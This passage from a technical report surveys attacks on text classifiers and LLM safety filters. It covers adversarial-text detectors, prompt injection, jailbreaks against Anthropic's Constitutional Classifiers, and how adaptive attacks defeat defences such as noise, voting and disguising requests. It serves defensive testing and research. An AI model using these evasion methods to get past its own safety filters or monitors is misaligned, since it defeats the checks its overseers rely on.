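A person can often recover the right answer in both cases, so false alarms take up time rather than reduce accuracy. At one minute per flag, moderators would spend 168 hours reviewing 10,088 flags to find 98 attacks. Moderators who find only about one attack per hundred flags may also stop taking the flags seriously.

Rusert showed that an attacker who can query both the classifier and the detector can deliberately cause false alarms by writing texts that the detector flags but the classifier still labels correctly. All three detectors in the study, WDR, FGWS and a method called UAPAD, raised many more false alarms on these texts. Training WDR on examples of the attack helped only a little. Ignoring flags when the classifier was very confident helped much more, but the detectors then missed more of the ordinary attacks.

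### Attackers who know about the detector

Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can query only the classifier, and they report no test in which the attacker knew about RTD-Guard. ELECTRA is public, so an informed attacker could run it and avoid the replacements it flags. BAE's replacements fit their context well, but they were not chosen to evade ELECTRA. The 98.1% detection rate therefore applies to attackers unaware of the detector.

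Wang and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier detectors for adversarial text had been tested only in this way. They then let five attacks query the detector and classifier together, using a convolutional network on AG News:

| Accuracy under five attacks | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker queries the detector too |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 75.8% to 80.0% | 42.7% to 50.9% |
| RS&V | 84.1% to 88.1% | 81.4% to 89.4% |

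FGWS lost most of its benefit, presumably because the attacks could use common words, which FGWS doesn't replace. The experiment didn't include DISP because its extra models made the attacks require too much computation.

RS&V stayed accurate under attack, but perhaps only because its random substitutions disrupted the attacker's search. Under one attack, accuracy was higher when the attacker could query the detector (89.4%) than when it couldn't (88.1%), although extra access can't hurt an attacker who uses it well. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

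Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against an attacker who knew how it worked but couldn't see inside the classifier. The attack continued after the label changed, until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label, which moved the text closer to normal examples of that label. They measured the effect on IMDB with AUC, the chance that a detector finds a random adversarial text more suspicious than a random clean one. RDE's AUC fell by 3 to 6 points, to between 92.0% and 94.7%. Adjusting the classifier with 80 attacked texts recovered part of the loss. FGWS and the perplexity detector did slightly better than before, because the stronger attack changed more words. These figures don't show how many attacks RDE would still catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

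An attacker with full access to the model can easily evade RDE by targeting its density score directly. The resulting texts had more grammatical errors and were less faithful to the originals, so Yoo and colleagues argue that a person or another kind of detector could catch them. However, a person would have to read the texts that RDE had let through, and a second detector would add false alarms.

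## Large language models as classifiers and as safety filters

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far are BERT or smaller models. Crude edits fool large language models less often, as would be expected of models trained on far more text and far more ways of wording the same thing. This advantage is much smaller against attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

### A trained head or a prompt

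A large language model predicts the next token of a text. It turns the text into a vector $h$ and multiplies this by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each possible next token a logit. To make a classifier, a developer can replace that matrix with a much smaller one, $W$, that has one row per label:

$$s = W h$$

This small matrix is the classification head. The developer then trains the model on labelled examples, as with BERT.

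The other way is to leave the model unchanged and describe the task in a prompt, such as "Is the message below spam?" A program then converts the model's answer into a label. This needs no labelled examples, and the policy can be changed by rewording the prompt. An attacker often sees only the answer, not scores. But the model receives the instructions and the message as one stream of text, so an attacker can put instructions in the message. This is called prompt injection. A classifier with a trained head is much less exposed to it because its output doesn't depend on following instructions.

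### Size alone does not reliably help

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) put classification heads on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had between 0.5 and 14 billion. They trained each classifier on 20,000 examples per task.

Two of the six tasks were detecting spam emails and classifying IMDB reviews. Helpful and Harmless each show two conversations with a chatbot and ask in which one it behaved better in that respect. PasswordMatch asks whether two strings are the same, and WordLength which of two words is longer. The table shows clean accuracy for the smallest and largest models, taking the worst of several training runs:

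| Task | Pythia 7.6M | Pythia 11.6B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | 99.5% | 99.5% | – | – |
| WordLength | 87.6% | 96.0% | – | – |

All three attacks append text to the original. RandomToken adds ten random tokens and keeps drawing new ones until the predicted label changes or the budget runs out. GCG, a white-box attack, also adds ten tokens but uses gradients to improve them one at a time, much as HotFlip does. BEAST is a black-box attack that builds a 25-token ending with beam search. Added text can't change the correct label in two of the tasks, and for the others Howe and colleagues checked a sample of attacked texts by hand.

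On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all the reviews it had labelled correctly, but the largest on fewer than 20%. The largest model therefore still labelled more than about 76% of all reviews correctly under attack. But on Spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam.

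The success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more computation. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation, the trend lines that Howe and colleagues fitted have the form

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = B\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $B$ and $a$ depend on the model and the task. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. Four times the computation doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a success rate of 18%.

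### Adversarial training on larger models

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and the full range of Pythia sizes. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some clean. They strengthened the attack from round to round because a fixed attack soon stopped working.

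After five rounds, the success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Accuracy on unattacked validation texts usually stayed level or rose. Every Pythia model trained against GCG kept or improved its initial accuracy. The validation set had only 500 texts, so a loss of one percentage point would be five texts and could easily go unnoticed, but a ten-point loss like RobEn's would have been obvious.

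One likely reason these defences reduce performance on clean inputs so little is that the attacks only add text, which leaves all the evidence for the correct label in place. A model can learn to ignore gibberish at the end of an email without ignoring any word that matters in ordinary emails. Synonym attacks remove informative words, so a model that resists them may have to rely less on those words in all inputs, including clean ones.

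Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, which likewise adds its text at the end of the input. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model of any size was reliably robust, though Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because it takes so much computation. Training seems to have made the models robust to strange text near the end of the input, with larger models robust over a slightly wider range of positions.

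Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness. However, they were less compute-efficient because each round took much more computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a round takes about 1,500 times as much for the largest Pythia model as for the smallest. To match the smallest in compute efficiency, the largest would have to learn from about 1/1,500 as many examples, but its advantage was far smaller than that.

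### Why a slope below 1 favours the attacker

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how this grows as the defender spends more on adversarial training. Let $A$ be the attacker's computation and $D$ the defender's. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results lie close to a straight line with slope $s$, which means

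$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

If $s$ were 1, doubling $D$ would double $A$, and the success rate would stay at 2% when both sides doubled their spending. But the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by only about 1.4. An attacker who also doubles their spending therefore exceeds $A$, and the success rate rises above 2%.

This holds for a model of fixed size. With the same amount of adversarial training, attackers needed more compute to break larger models. If that trend continues, defenders who keep moving to larger models could eventually have the advantage, but this extrapolates well beyond the models tested.

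The slope also compares growth rates, not total resources used. The defender trains the model once, whereas $A$ measures the resources needed to attack a single text. A spammer who needs a new ending for each of a million emails must spend $A$ a million times, unless one ending works on many of them.

### Prompted models on altered text

Simple edits rarely fool good prompted models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims. An older attack that follows fixed recipes, such as adding typos, swapping synonyms or paraphrasing without feedback, succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts.

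They then let a language model rewrite each text, told it whether the classifier's answer had changed, and gave it up to eight more chances to revise. The table puts clean accuracy beside accuracy after this attack, which follows from the published success rates:

| Task | GPT-4o: clean | GPT-4o: attacked | Llama-3-70B: clean | Llama-3-70B: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 99% | 48% | 96% | 35% |
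| Spam, second dataset | 95% | 50% | 99% | 38% |
| Hate speech | 93% | 3% | 89% | 1% |
| Toxic comments | 100% | 25% | 100% | 14% |
| False claims | 87% | 30% | 69% | 0% |

The clean figures cover only texts from the harmful class, so they don't show how often these classifiers would block legitimate messages.

The figures after the attack probably make the models look worse than they are, because some rewrites changed the text enough that a different answer may be correct. The attack used another prompt to check that each rewrite was similar to the original, but Sultana and colleagues found that many rewrites were milder. One insulting comment lost its profanity and most of its hostility. A false claim that a member of Congress was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became a claim that the politician had supported it, which may well be true.

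The spam results are more convincing, though they have a similar weakness. The rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A real spammer would have to put those details back, and the classifier might then flag the message as spam.

A perplexity detector set to flag 1% of clean texts missed at least 91% of these rewrites. A detector made by prompting a language model did worse than chance. On toxic comments with GPT-4o, it flagged 26% of the clean texts but only 4% of the rewritten ones, perhaps because the rewrites were more polite. Paraphrasing the input before classification corrected 22% to 25% of the successful spam attacks on GPT-4o, and at most 10% of those on the other tasks.

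Prompt injection worked on Llama-3-70B 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, but never more than 6% of the time on GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training, which taught it to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's text. Injected instructions are also easy to spot. The prompted detector that missed nearly all the rewrites caught every injection and flagged no clean texts.

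Later work also finds that crude edits have become much less effective. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that current language models tolerate heavy character noise, even when it completely breaks up the usual tokens. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a decision model called Jev, finds that synonym swaps and distracting sentences barely affect the model.

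Disguising the whole text is more effective. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems to look like programming tasks, at three levels of disguise, while keeping them recognisable to people. On the larger Qwen3 models, classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors lost much of their accuracy even at the mildest level. Methods without this training kept some accuracy at the first two levels, but all methods scored close to zero at the third. The trained classifiers had evidently learned to link programming vocabulary with the programming label, just as BERT linked "online" with technology news.

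### Misinformation and moderation

A platform that filters misinformation must expect users to rewrite blocked posts until they get through. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that tests classifiers against such rewriting. It covers four tasks: recognising heavily partisan news, propaganda and rumours, and checking claims against evidence. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The attacker knows the classifier's scores, general design and training data, and can make unlimited queries, which the benchmark counts.

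Most tests set a minimum similarity and count how many attacks succeed. BODEGA instead gives each altered text $x'$ a score:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[f(x') \ne f(x)] \times \text{Sem}(x, x') \times \text{Char}(x, x')$$

Sem is a trained model's score, between 0 and 1, for how similar the texts are in meaning. Char is 1 minus the ratio of the number of single-character edits between the texts to the length of the longer one.

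In one example, a classifier labelled a sentence about US policy towards Russia, which begins "Despite the hysteria of the left", as propaganda with 95% confidence. On its 26th attempt, BERT-Attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and the classifier switched to the opposite label with 55% confidence. The substitution takes six edits in a sentence of 131 characters, so Char is 0.95. If Sem were 0.90, the score would be 1 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. The change affects the logic of the sentence, but "hysteria" remains, so the propaganda label presumably still applies.

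In BODEGA's untargeted setting, any change of label counts as a success, even from a wrong label to the right one. The score therefore isn't comparable with the attack success rates elsewhere, which start from correctly labelled texts. The targeted setting avoids this problem by using only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly identified.

Przybyła and colleagues compared BERT with the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model GEMMA. Attacks on GEMMA were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. Like Howe and colleagues' results on spam, this counts against relying on model size for robustness. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses the same tasks and scoring, so new attacks are easier to compare with older ones.

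Random noise is a much weaker test of a classifier than a search for changes that fool it. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation classifier and tests it on Singlish, the English spoken in Singapore, with random changes to capitals, punctuation and spelling. The classifier's F1 score fell from 87.1% to 85.6%, while that of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0% to 52.2%. The score of an earlier version of LionGuard rose from 58.4% to 64.2%, possibly because the noise made it flag more texts.

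*EvoHarmBench* (2026) tested moderation models against repeated rewriting that imitates how people evade filters. Several smaller models had failure rates above 92%, counting only rewrites that stayed readable. Large general-purpose models were less vulnerable but still failed often. Tests with a single attempt considerably underestimated how vulnerable the models were.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

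A safety filter is a classifier that should block requests to a chatbot for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and let everything else through. Blocking a harmless request is a wrongful refusal, the filter's error on clean queries. The adversarial queries are jailbreaks, harmful requests disguised to get past the safeguards.

The filter gives each request a score and refuses if the score reaches a threshold. The table shows how this might work, with invented numbers:

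| Threshold | Harmless requests refused, per 10,000 | Plain harmful requests blocked | Disguised harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 85% | 35% |

Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The lower threshold matters most for disguised requests, because a disguise works by lowering the score. For example, a request that scores 0.9 in plain words and 0.4 in disguise gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2.

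If the score is the true probability $p$ that a request is harmful, the best threshold depends only on how bad each error is. Let $H$ be the harm from answering a harmful request and $R$ the harm from refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when $pH > (1-p)R$, which gives

$$p > \frac{R}{R+H}$$

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the filter should refuse when the probability $p$ that a request is harmful reaches 1%. This rule fails when a harmful request is successfully disguised, because the disguise makes the filter's estimate of $p$ too low.

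A threshold that suits one policy may not suit another. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested moderation models under strict and loose definitions of harmful content. The F1 score of one model, Qwen3Guard, dropped by 19.2% on user prompts when the definition changed from strict to loose. Filters with graded risk scores and separately chosen thresholds were more robust to such changes.

### Constitutional Classifiers

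Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the chatbot's reply as it appears. The training data also include paraphrases, translations and known types of jailbreak, so the method is a form of adversarial training.

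The prototype filter was designed with robustness as the only priority. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the filter would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues added many more examples of permitted content. They also chose new thresholds for the two classifiers, keeping the combination that, of those they tried, blocked the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. One limit allowed the wrongful refusal rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer conversations.

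Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be close to zero or about twice the measured one.

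Sharma and colleagues also compared these trained filters with three ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same job. The trained filters, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and used less computation. Among trained filters, larger models were consistently more robust at the same rate of wrongful refusals. This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that size helps more reliably once training includes attacks.

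The 4.4% figure comes from attacks prepared in advance. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, 339 participants got past at least the first of eight questions. Four people got through all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Participants had quicker feedback than a real attacker would, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged throughout.

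### A cheaper filter with fewer refusals

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It judges each reply together with the request, because attackers had found replies that looked harmless on their own. They measured robustness by paying people to attack each system and counting high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

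| System | Computation, relative to the older filter | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings come from checking most traffic cheaply. If the first check costs $c_1$ per conversation, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of conversations goes on to the second, the average cost is

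$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

With two classifiers in sequence, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second on everything. The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a single layer of weights applied to values Claude has already computed while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, or an eighth of the previous figure.

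This arrangement also keeps refusals low. A false alarm by the probe only sends the conversation to the second classifier, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks. The threshold needs to be that low because the second classifier does not check conversations that the probe lets through. For those the probe flags, the system combines both scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

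Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for the older type of filter, which would make the drop about 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The added computation improved much more clearly, falling from 23.7% to about 1% of the computation used to run the chatbot.

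The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older filter's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The rewards and questions also changed between tests. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one, which is better evidence that reading the request and reply together helps.

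Disguising a question to get past a filter can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions disguised in two ways, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive unreliable instructions, though the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

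A filter can wrongly refuse very few requests overall and still often refuse chemistry students, because most people never ask a chatbot about toxic chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers.

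## How to test that a defence keeps both kinds of accuracy

A classifier can score well under attack because few rewordings fool it, or because the attack's search rarely finds the ones that do. The reported accuracy can be the same in both cases, but a defence that only hinders the search may fail against a different search method. Clean accuracy is easier to measure, though a weak baseline or a small test set can hide a drop in it.

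### Votes that hide the attacker's progress

*SAFER* and RanMASK classify many random variations of each text. They can average the scores over the variations, or let each variation vote for a label and return the shares of the vote. Li and colleagues tried both on AG News and attacked each version with TextFooler:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, averaged scores | Under attack, votes |
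|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFER* | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

TextFooler chooses replacements by how far they lower the score of the true label. Suppose that replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers a review's average score for positive from 0.96 to 0.80. All the variations may still vote positive, so the attacker sees 100% before and after the change and can't tell "comical" from a synonym that has no effect. If no candidate lowers the score, TextFooler keeps the original word and tries the next one.

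Voting and averaging presumably give nearly every text the same label, so roughly the same rewordings should fool both versions. Most of *SAFER*'s extra 46.8 points would then come from the attacker's search failing to find those rewordings. RanMASK's results fit this explanation. With 5% of the words hidden, the variations are almost identical, the votes are nearly unanimous, and voting adds 47.1 points. With 90% hidden, the votes split more often, which gives the attacker more information, and voting adds only 10.0 points.

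Li and colleagues recommend testing a defence with averaged scores. A tester can also collect the rewordings that succeed against averaged scores and submit them to the voting version. Hiding scores makes real attacks harder, but a service can do that with an undefended classifier too, so the fair comparison for a voting defence is an undefended classifier that returns only labels.

### Defences that confuse the search on purpose

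Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, set out to mislead the attacker's search. They replace a trained classifier's last layer with five small networks, called heads. If head $j$ outputs the logits $h_j$, the classifier outputs

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j w_j h_j$$

where $w_j$ depends on how well the head suits the text, and $\alpha_j$ is a partly random weight between 0 and 1. Changing one word can change the mixture of heads, so the attacker compares scores that come from slightly different classifiers.

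SHIELD raised BERT's accuracy on MR's short film reviews from 8% to 26% under the TextFooler attack, and its F1 score on clean reviews from 84% to 86%. Across 14 published attacks, several types of network and three datasets, SHIELD raised accuracy in 154 of 168 cases. But none of those attacks was designed to target SHIELD, and Le and colleagues had tuned SHIELD's randomness on validation texts against two of them, TextFooler and DeepWordBug.

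Gupta and colleagues later retested SHIELD with BERT on MR. Clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.1%. "Adversarial accuracy" (100% minus the attack's success rate) rose only from 10.7% to 12.1% under TextFooler, and it fell under the other four attacks, for example from 37.3% to 22.3% under TextBugger.

Le and colleagues argue that repeating a query wouldn't help an attacker, because the same text always gets the same ranking of heads. If so, the defended classifier behaves much like a fixed one, and a search that keeps many candidates at once may still defeat it. In their test on MR, BERT's accuracy under particle swarm search was 14% without SHIELD and 12% with it, although SHIELD helped against the same attack on clickbait headlines.

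In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues add random noise between the classifier's layers. They prove that if the noise is small, the importance score an attacker measures for a word is normally distributed around its true value. An attacker can therefore remove most of the noise by repeating each query and averaging the results.

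In the invented film review, "funny" had an importance of 0.25 and "gripping" 0.18. If noise gives each measurement an independent standard deviation of 0.10, the attacker ranks them in the wrong order 31% of the time. Averaging 25 measurements of each word cuts the standard deviation to 0.02 and the error rate to less than 1%. The defence makes the attacker take about 25 times as many measurements, which may be useful, but the classifier still misclassifies the same rewordings.

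### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image defences whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on denying the attacker useful gradients. The paper's adaptive attacks defeated six of these seven completely, leaving at most 9% accuracy, and partly defeated the other.

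One of their methods deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Another deals with clean-up steps that have no usable gradient. It runs the step as normal, but computes the gradient as if the step had left the input unchanged. The same approximation could work against a spelling corrector, which leaves most words unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is only hindering the attacker's search, and most have a counterpart in text. Accuracy should fall close to zero if the attacker may change every word without limit. Allowing more changes should make attacks more successful, and random rewordings should not find errors that a directed search missed. Extra access should never make attacks less successful, though it seemed to in one test of RS&V.

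Two years later, nearly all new image defences came with some adaptive test, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen that they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A common fault in the tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. However, no single attack worked on every defence, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

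They also warn about attacks that pursue the wrong objective. Against a detector, for instance, a search that only lowers the true label's score may produce texts that the detector flags. In one attack on images, they instead picked an ordinary input from another class and altered the attacked input until the network represented the two the same way. A text version would be a natural test for RDE, which checks whether a text's internal vector looks typical of its label.

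For the defences in this report, an adaptive attack would need at least the following:

| Defence | What the attack should do |
|---|---|
| Random noise, masking or swaps | Average repeated queries before comparing candidates |
| Votes | Search with the averaged scores, or use a label-only search |
| Corrector or rewriter | Query it together with the classifier |
| Detector | Look for texts that are misclassified and also unsuspicious |
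| Synonym list or shared codes | Take replacements from outside the list |
| Adversarial training | Search again on the trained model, with other kinds of edit too |

Testers can check a defence's assumptions by removing a restriction on the attacks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that typo correctors and robust encodings work only if attacks leave the first and last letters of words unchanged, and that attacks without this restriction succeed 100% of the time. Newer systems still have this problem. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), prompt-injection defences that did well on fixed benchmarks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks.

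### Synonym lists and other kinds of edit

A defender who trains on the attacker's own synonym list gets a better result than one who has to guess it. Li and colleagues measured the difference on AG News under TextFooler:

| Defence | Clean: separate lists | Clean: attacker's list | Under attack: separate lists | Under attack: attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFER* | 94.3% | 93.8% | 31.8% | 46.6% |
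| DNE | 93.9% | 93.4% | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 91.4% | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Using the attacker's list raised accuracy under attack by 11 to 16 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9. A real defender can't choose the attacker's words, so the result with separate lists is more realistic. Even with separate lists, about 70% of the words in the defender's list were also in the attacker's vocabulary, and the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms for those words.

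A defence may also work against only one kind of edit. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* trained BERT on SST-2's film-review sentences with the TRADES loss, using either a character attack called Charmer or a word attack called TextGrad:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success rate, one character changed | Success rate, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
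| Against Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

A test with character edits alone would have made Charmer training look like a success, although TextFooler still beat it as often as before.

An attacker can also try several methods on the same text. FreeLB++ scored 51.5% under TextFooler and 41.8% under BERT-Attack on AG News, so at most 41.8% of the texts survived both. The true share may be far lower if the two attacks broke different texts, and it can't be calculated from the separate averages. A better measure counts a text as correct only if it survives every attack in the test.

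### How many queries to allow

Gupta and colleagues note that the field has no established protocol for testing robustness, and they set no limit on the number of queries an attack could make. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word because they thought it unfair to expect a defence to withstand massive querying.

The cap makes almost no difference to TextFooler. Its greedy search could use at most 2,245 queries on a 44-word news item, 45 more than the cap allows. Against undefended BERT on AG News, it used an average of 317 queries with the cap and 334 in the test without one.

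The cap does limit more thorough searches. Li and colleagues left out genetic and particle swarm attacks because these were slow and did poorly within the limit. Particle swarm search, the most successful method in Yoo and colleagues' comparison, needed nearly 29,000 queries per review. A cap also favours noisy defences, because it excludes the obvious adaptive attack of repeating each query. Repeating each of TextFooler's 317 queries 25 times would take about 7,900 queries, which is over this limit.

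A cap on the attack's queries is appropriate if the service enforces one, though an attacker with many accounts may get around it. Otherwise, testers should raise the query budget until further queries reveal no new errors, and report accuracy under attack at several budgets.

Settings other than the budget can also affect the result. In Gupta and colleagues' test on AG News, *SAFER* lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 94.9% to 91.2% and its adversarial accuracy under TextFooler from 18.2% to 15.7%. In Li and colleagues' test, it raised accuracy under the same attack by 12.7 points. TextFooler rarely comes close to using the full budget, so the difference probably comes from other choices, such as the limit on changed words or the way *SAFER* combined its predictions.

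### Why a few fixed edits prove little

Hummel and colleagues' fixed edits got no additional spam past their DistilBERT filter, but they tested the edits on only a small set of messages. If all ten messages in a test stay blocked, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

A larger sample of fixed edits still couldn't replace a search guided by the filter's outputs, as Mozes and colleagues' test with random synonyms showed. Hummel and colleagues therefore say their result doesn't show that spam filters of this type are robust in general.

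One message in their test also shows why a normalisation step needs testing on ordinary spam. The filter missed the original message but caught it once digits had replaced some letters. The filter missed it again when the normalisation step ran first.

### Which undefended model to compare with

How much clean accuracy a defence appears to lose depends on the undefended model it is compared with. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with several undefended baselines. The adversarially trained classifiers averaged 7.7 to 29.5 points lower in clean accuracy than the best undefended model, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. The gap was only 3.5 to 17.5 points when the undefended models had the same or a similar design.

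Comparing the defended model with an undefended one that has the same design, training data and amount of tuning shows how much the defence itself reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Comparing it with the best undefended model available shows how much accuracy a service loses by choosing the defended model, including any loss from using an older or smaller network.

An undefended model that only roughly matches the defended one can make the accuracy gap look too large or too small. Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the models and used related designs for another 94. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points across all matches but 14.0 across the exact ones. In another group, the most robust model appeared to beat its undefended counterpart by 0.17 points, but the counterpart was a shallower network half as wide.

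Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy less in text than in images, so these gaps don't show how much accuracy a text classifier would lose. But the problem of choosing a baseline is the same. Undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News is 94.2% in Jin and colleagues' paper, 94.5% in Li and colleagues', 94.9% in Gupta and colleagues' and 95.1% in Singh and colleagues'. FreeLB++ scored 95.1%, which is 0.6 points above the baseline in its own paper but equal to the highest of these four baselines.

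### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy differs somewhat from the accuracy on all the texts the classifier could receive. If the measured accuracy is $p$ on $n$ texts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is 0.5 points for an accuracy of 94.5% on AG News's 7,600 test items, and 3.1 points for an accuracy of 50% on 1,000 attacked texts. Clean accuracy usually has a smaller margin because it is closer to 100% and takes little enough compute to measure on the whole test set.

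These margins are a poor way to compare two models on the same texts. Most texts are easy for both models, and only those on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the defended model labels correctly, and $c$ the number that only the undefended one does. McNemar's test uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and treats a value beyond ±1.96 as unlikely to be chance.

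FreeLB++ labelled about 46 more AG News items correctly than BERT. If FreeLB++ alone was right on 123 items and BERT alone on 77, $z$ is 3.25, which is strong evidence of a real gain. If those counts were 323 and 277, $z$ is 1.88, and chance remains a plausible explanation. Both cases give the same pair of accuracies, so readers can't run the test unless the paper reports the two counts, $b$ and $c$, or publishes the models' predictions.

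A defence may lower clean accuracy even when a test finds no significant drop, so it is more informative to state the largest loss that the data still allow. If one model is right and the other wrong on 3% of texts, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 0.4 points with 7,600 texts but 1.5 points with 500, so a test on 500 texts could easily miss a one-point loss.

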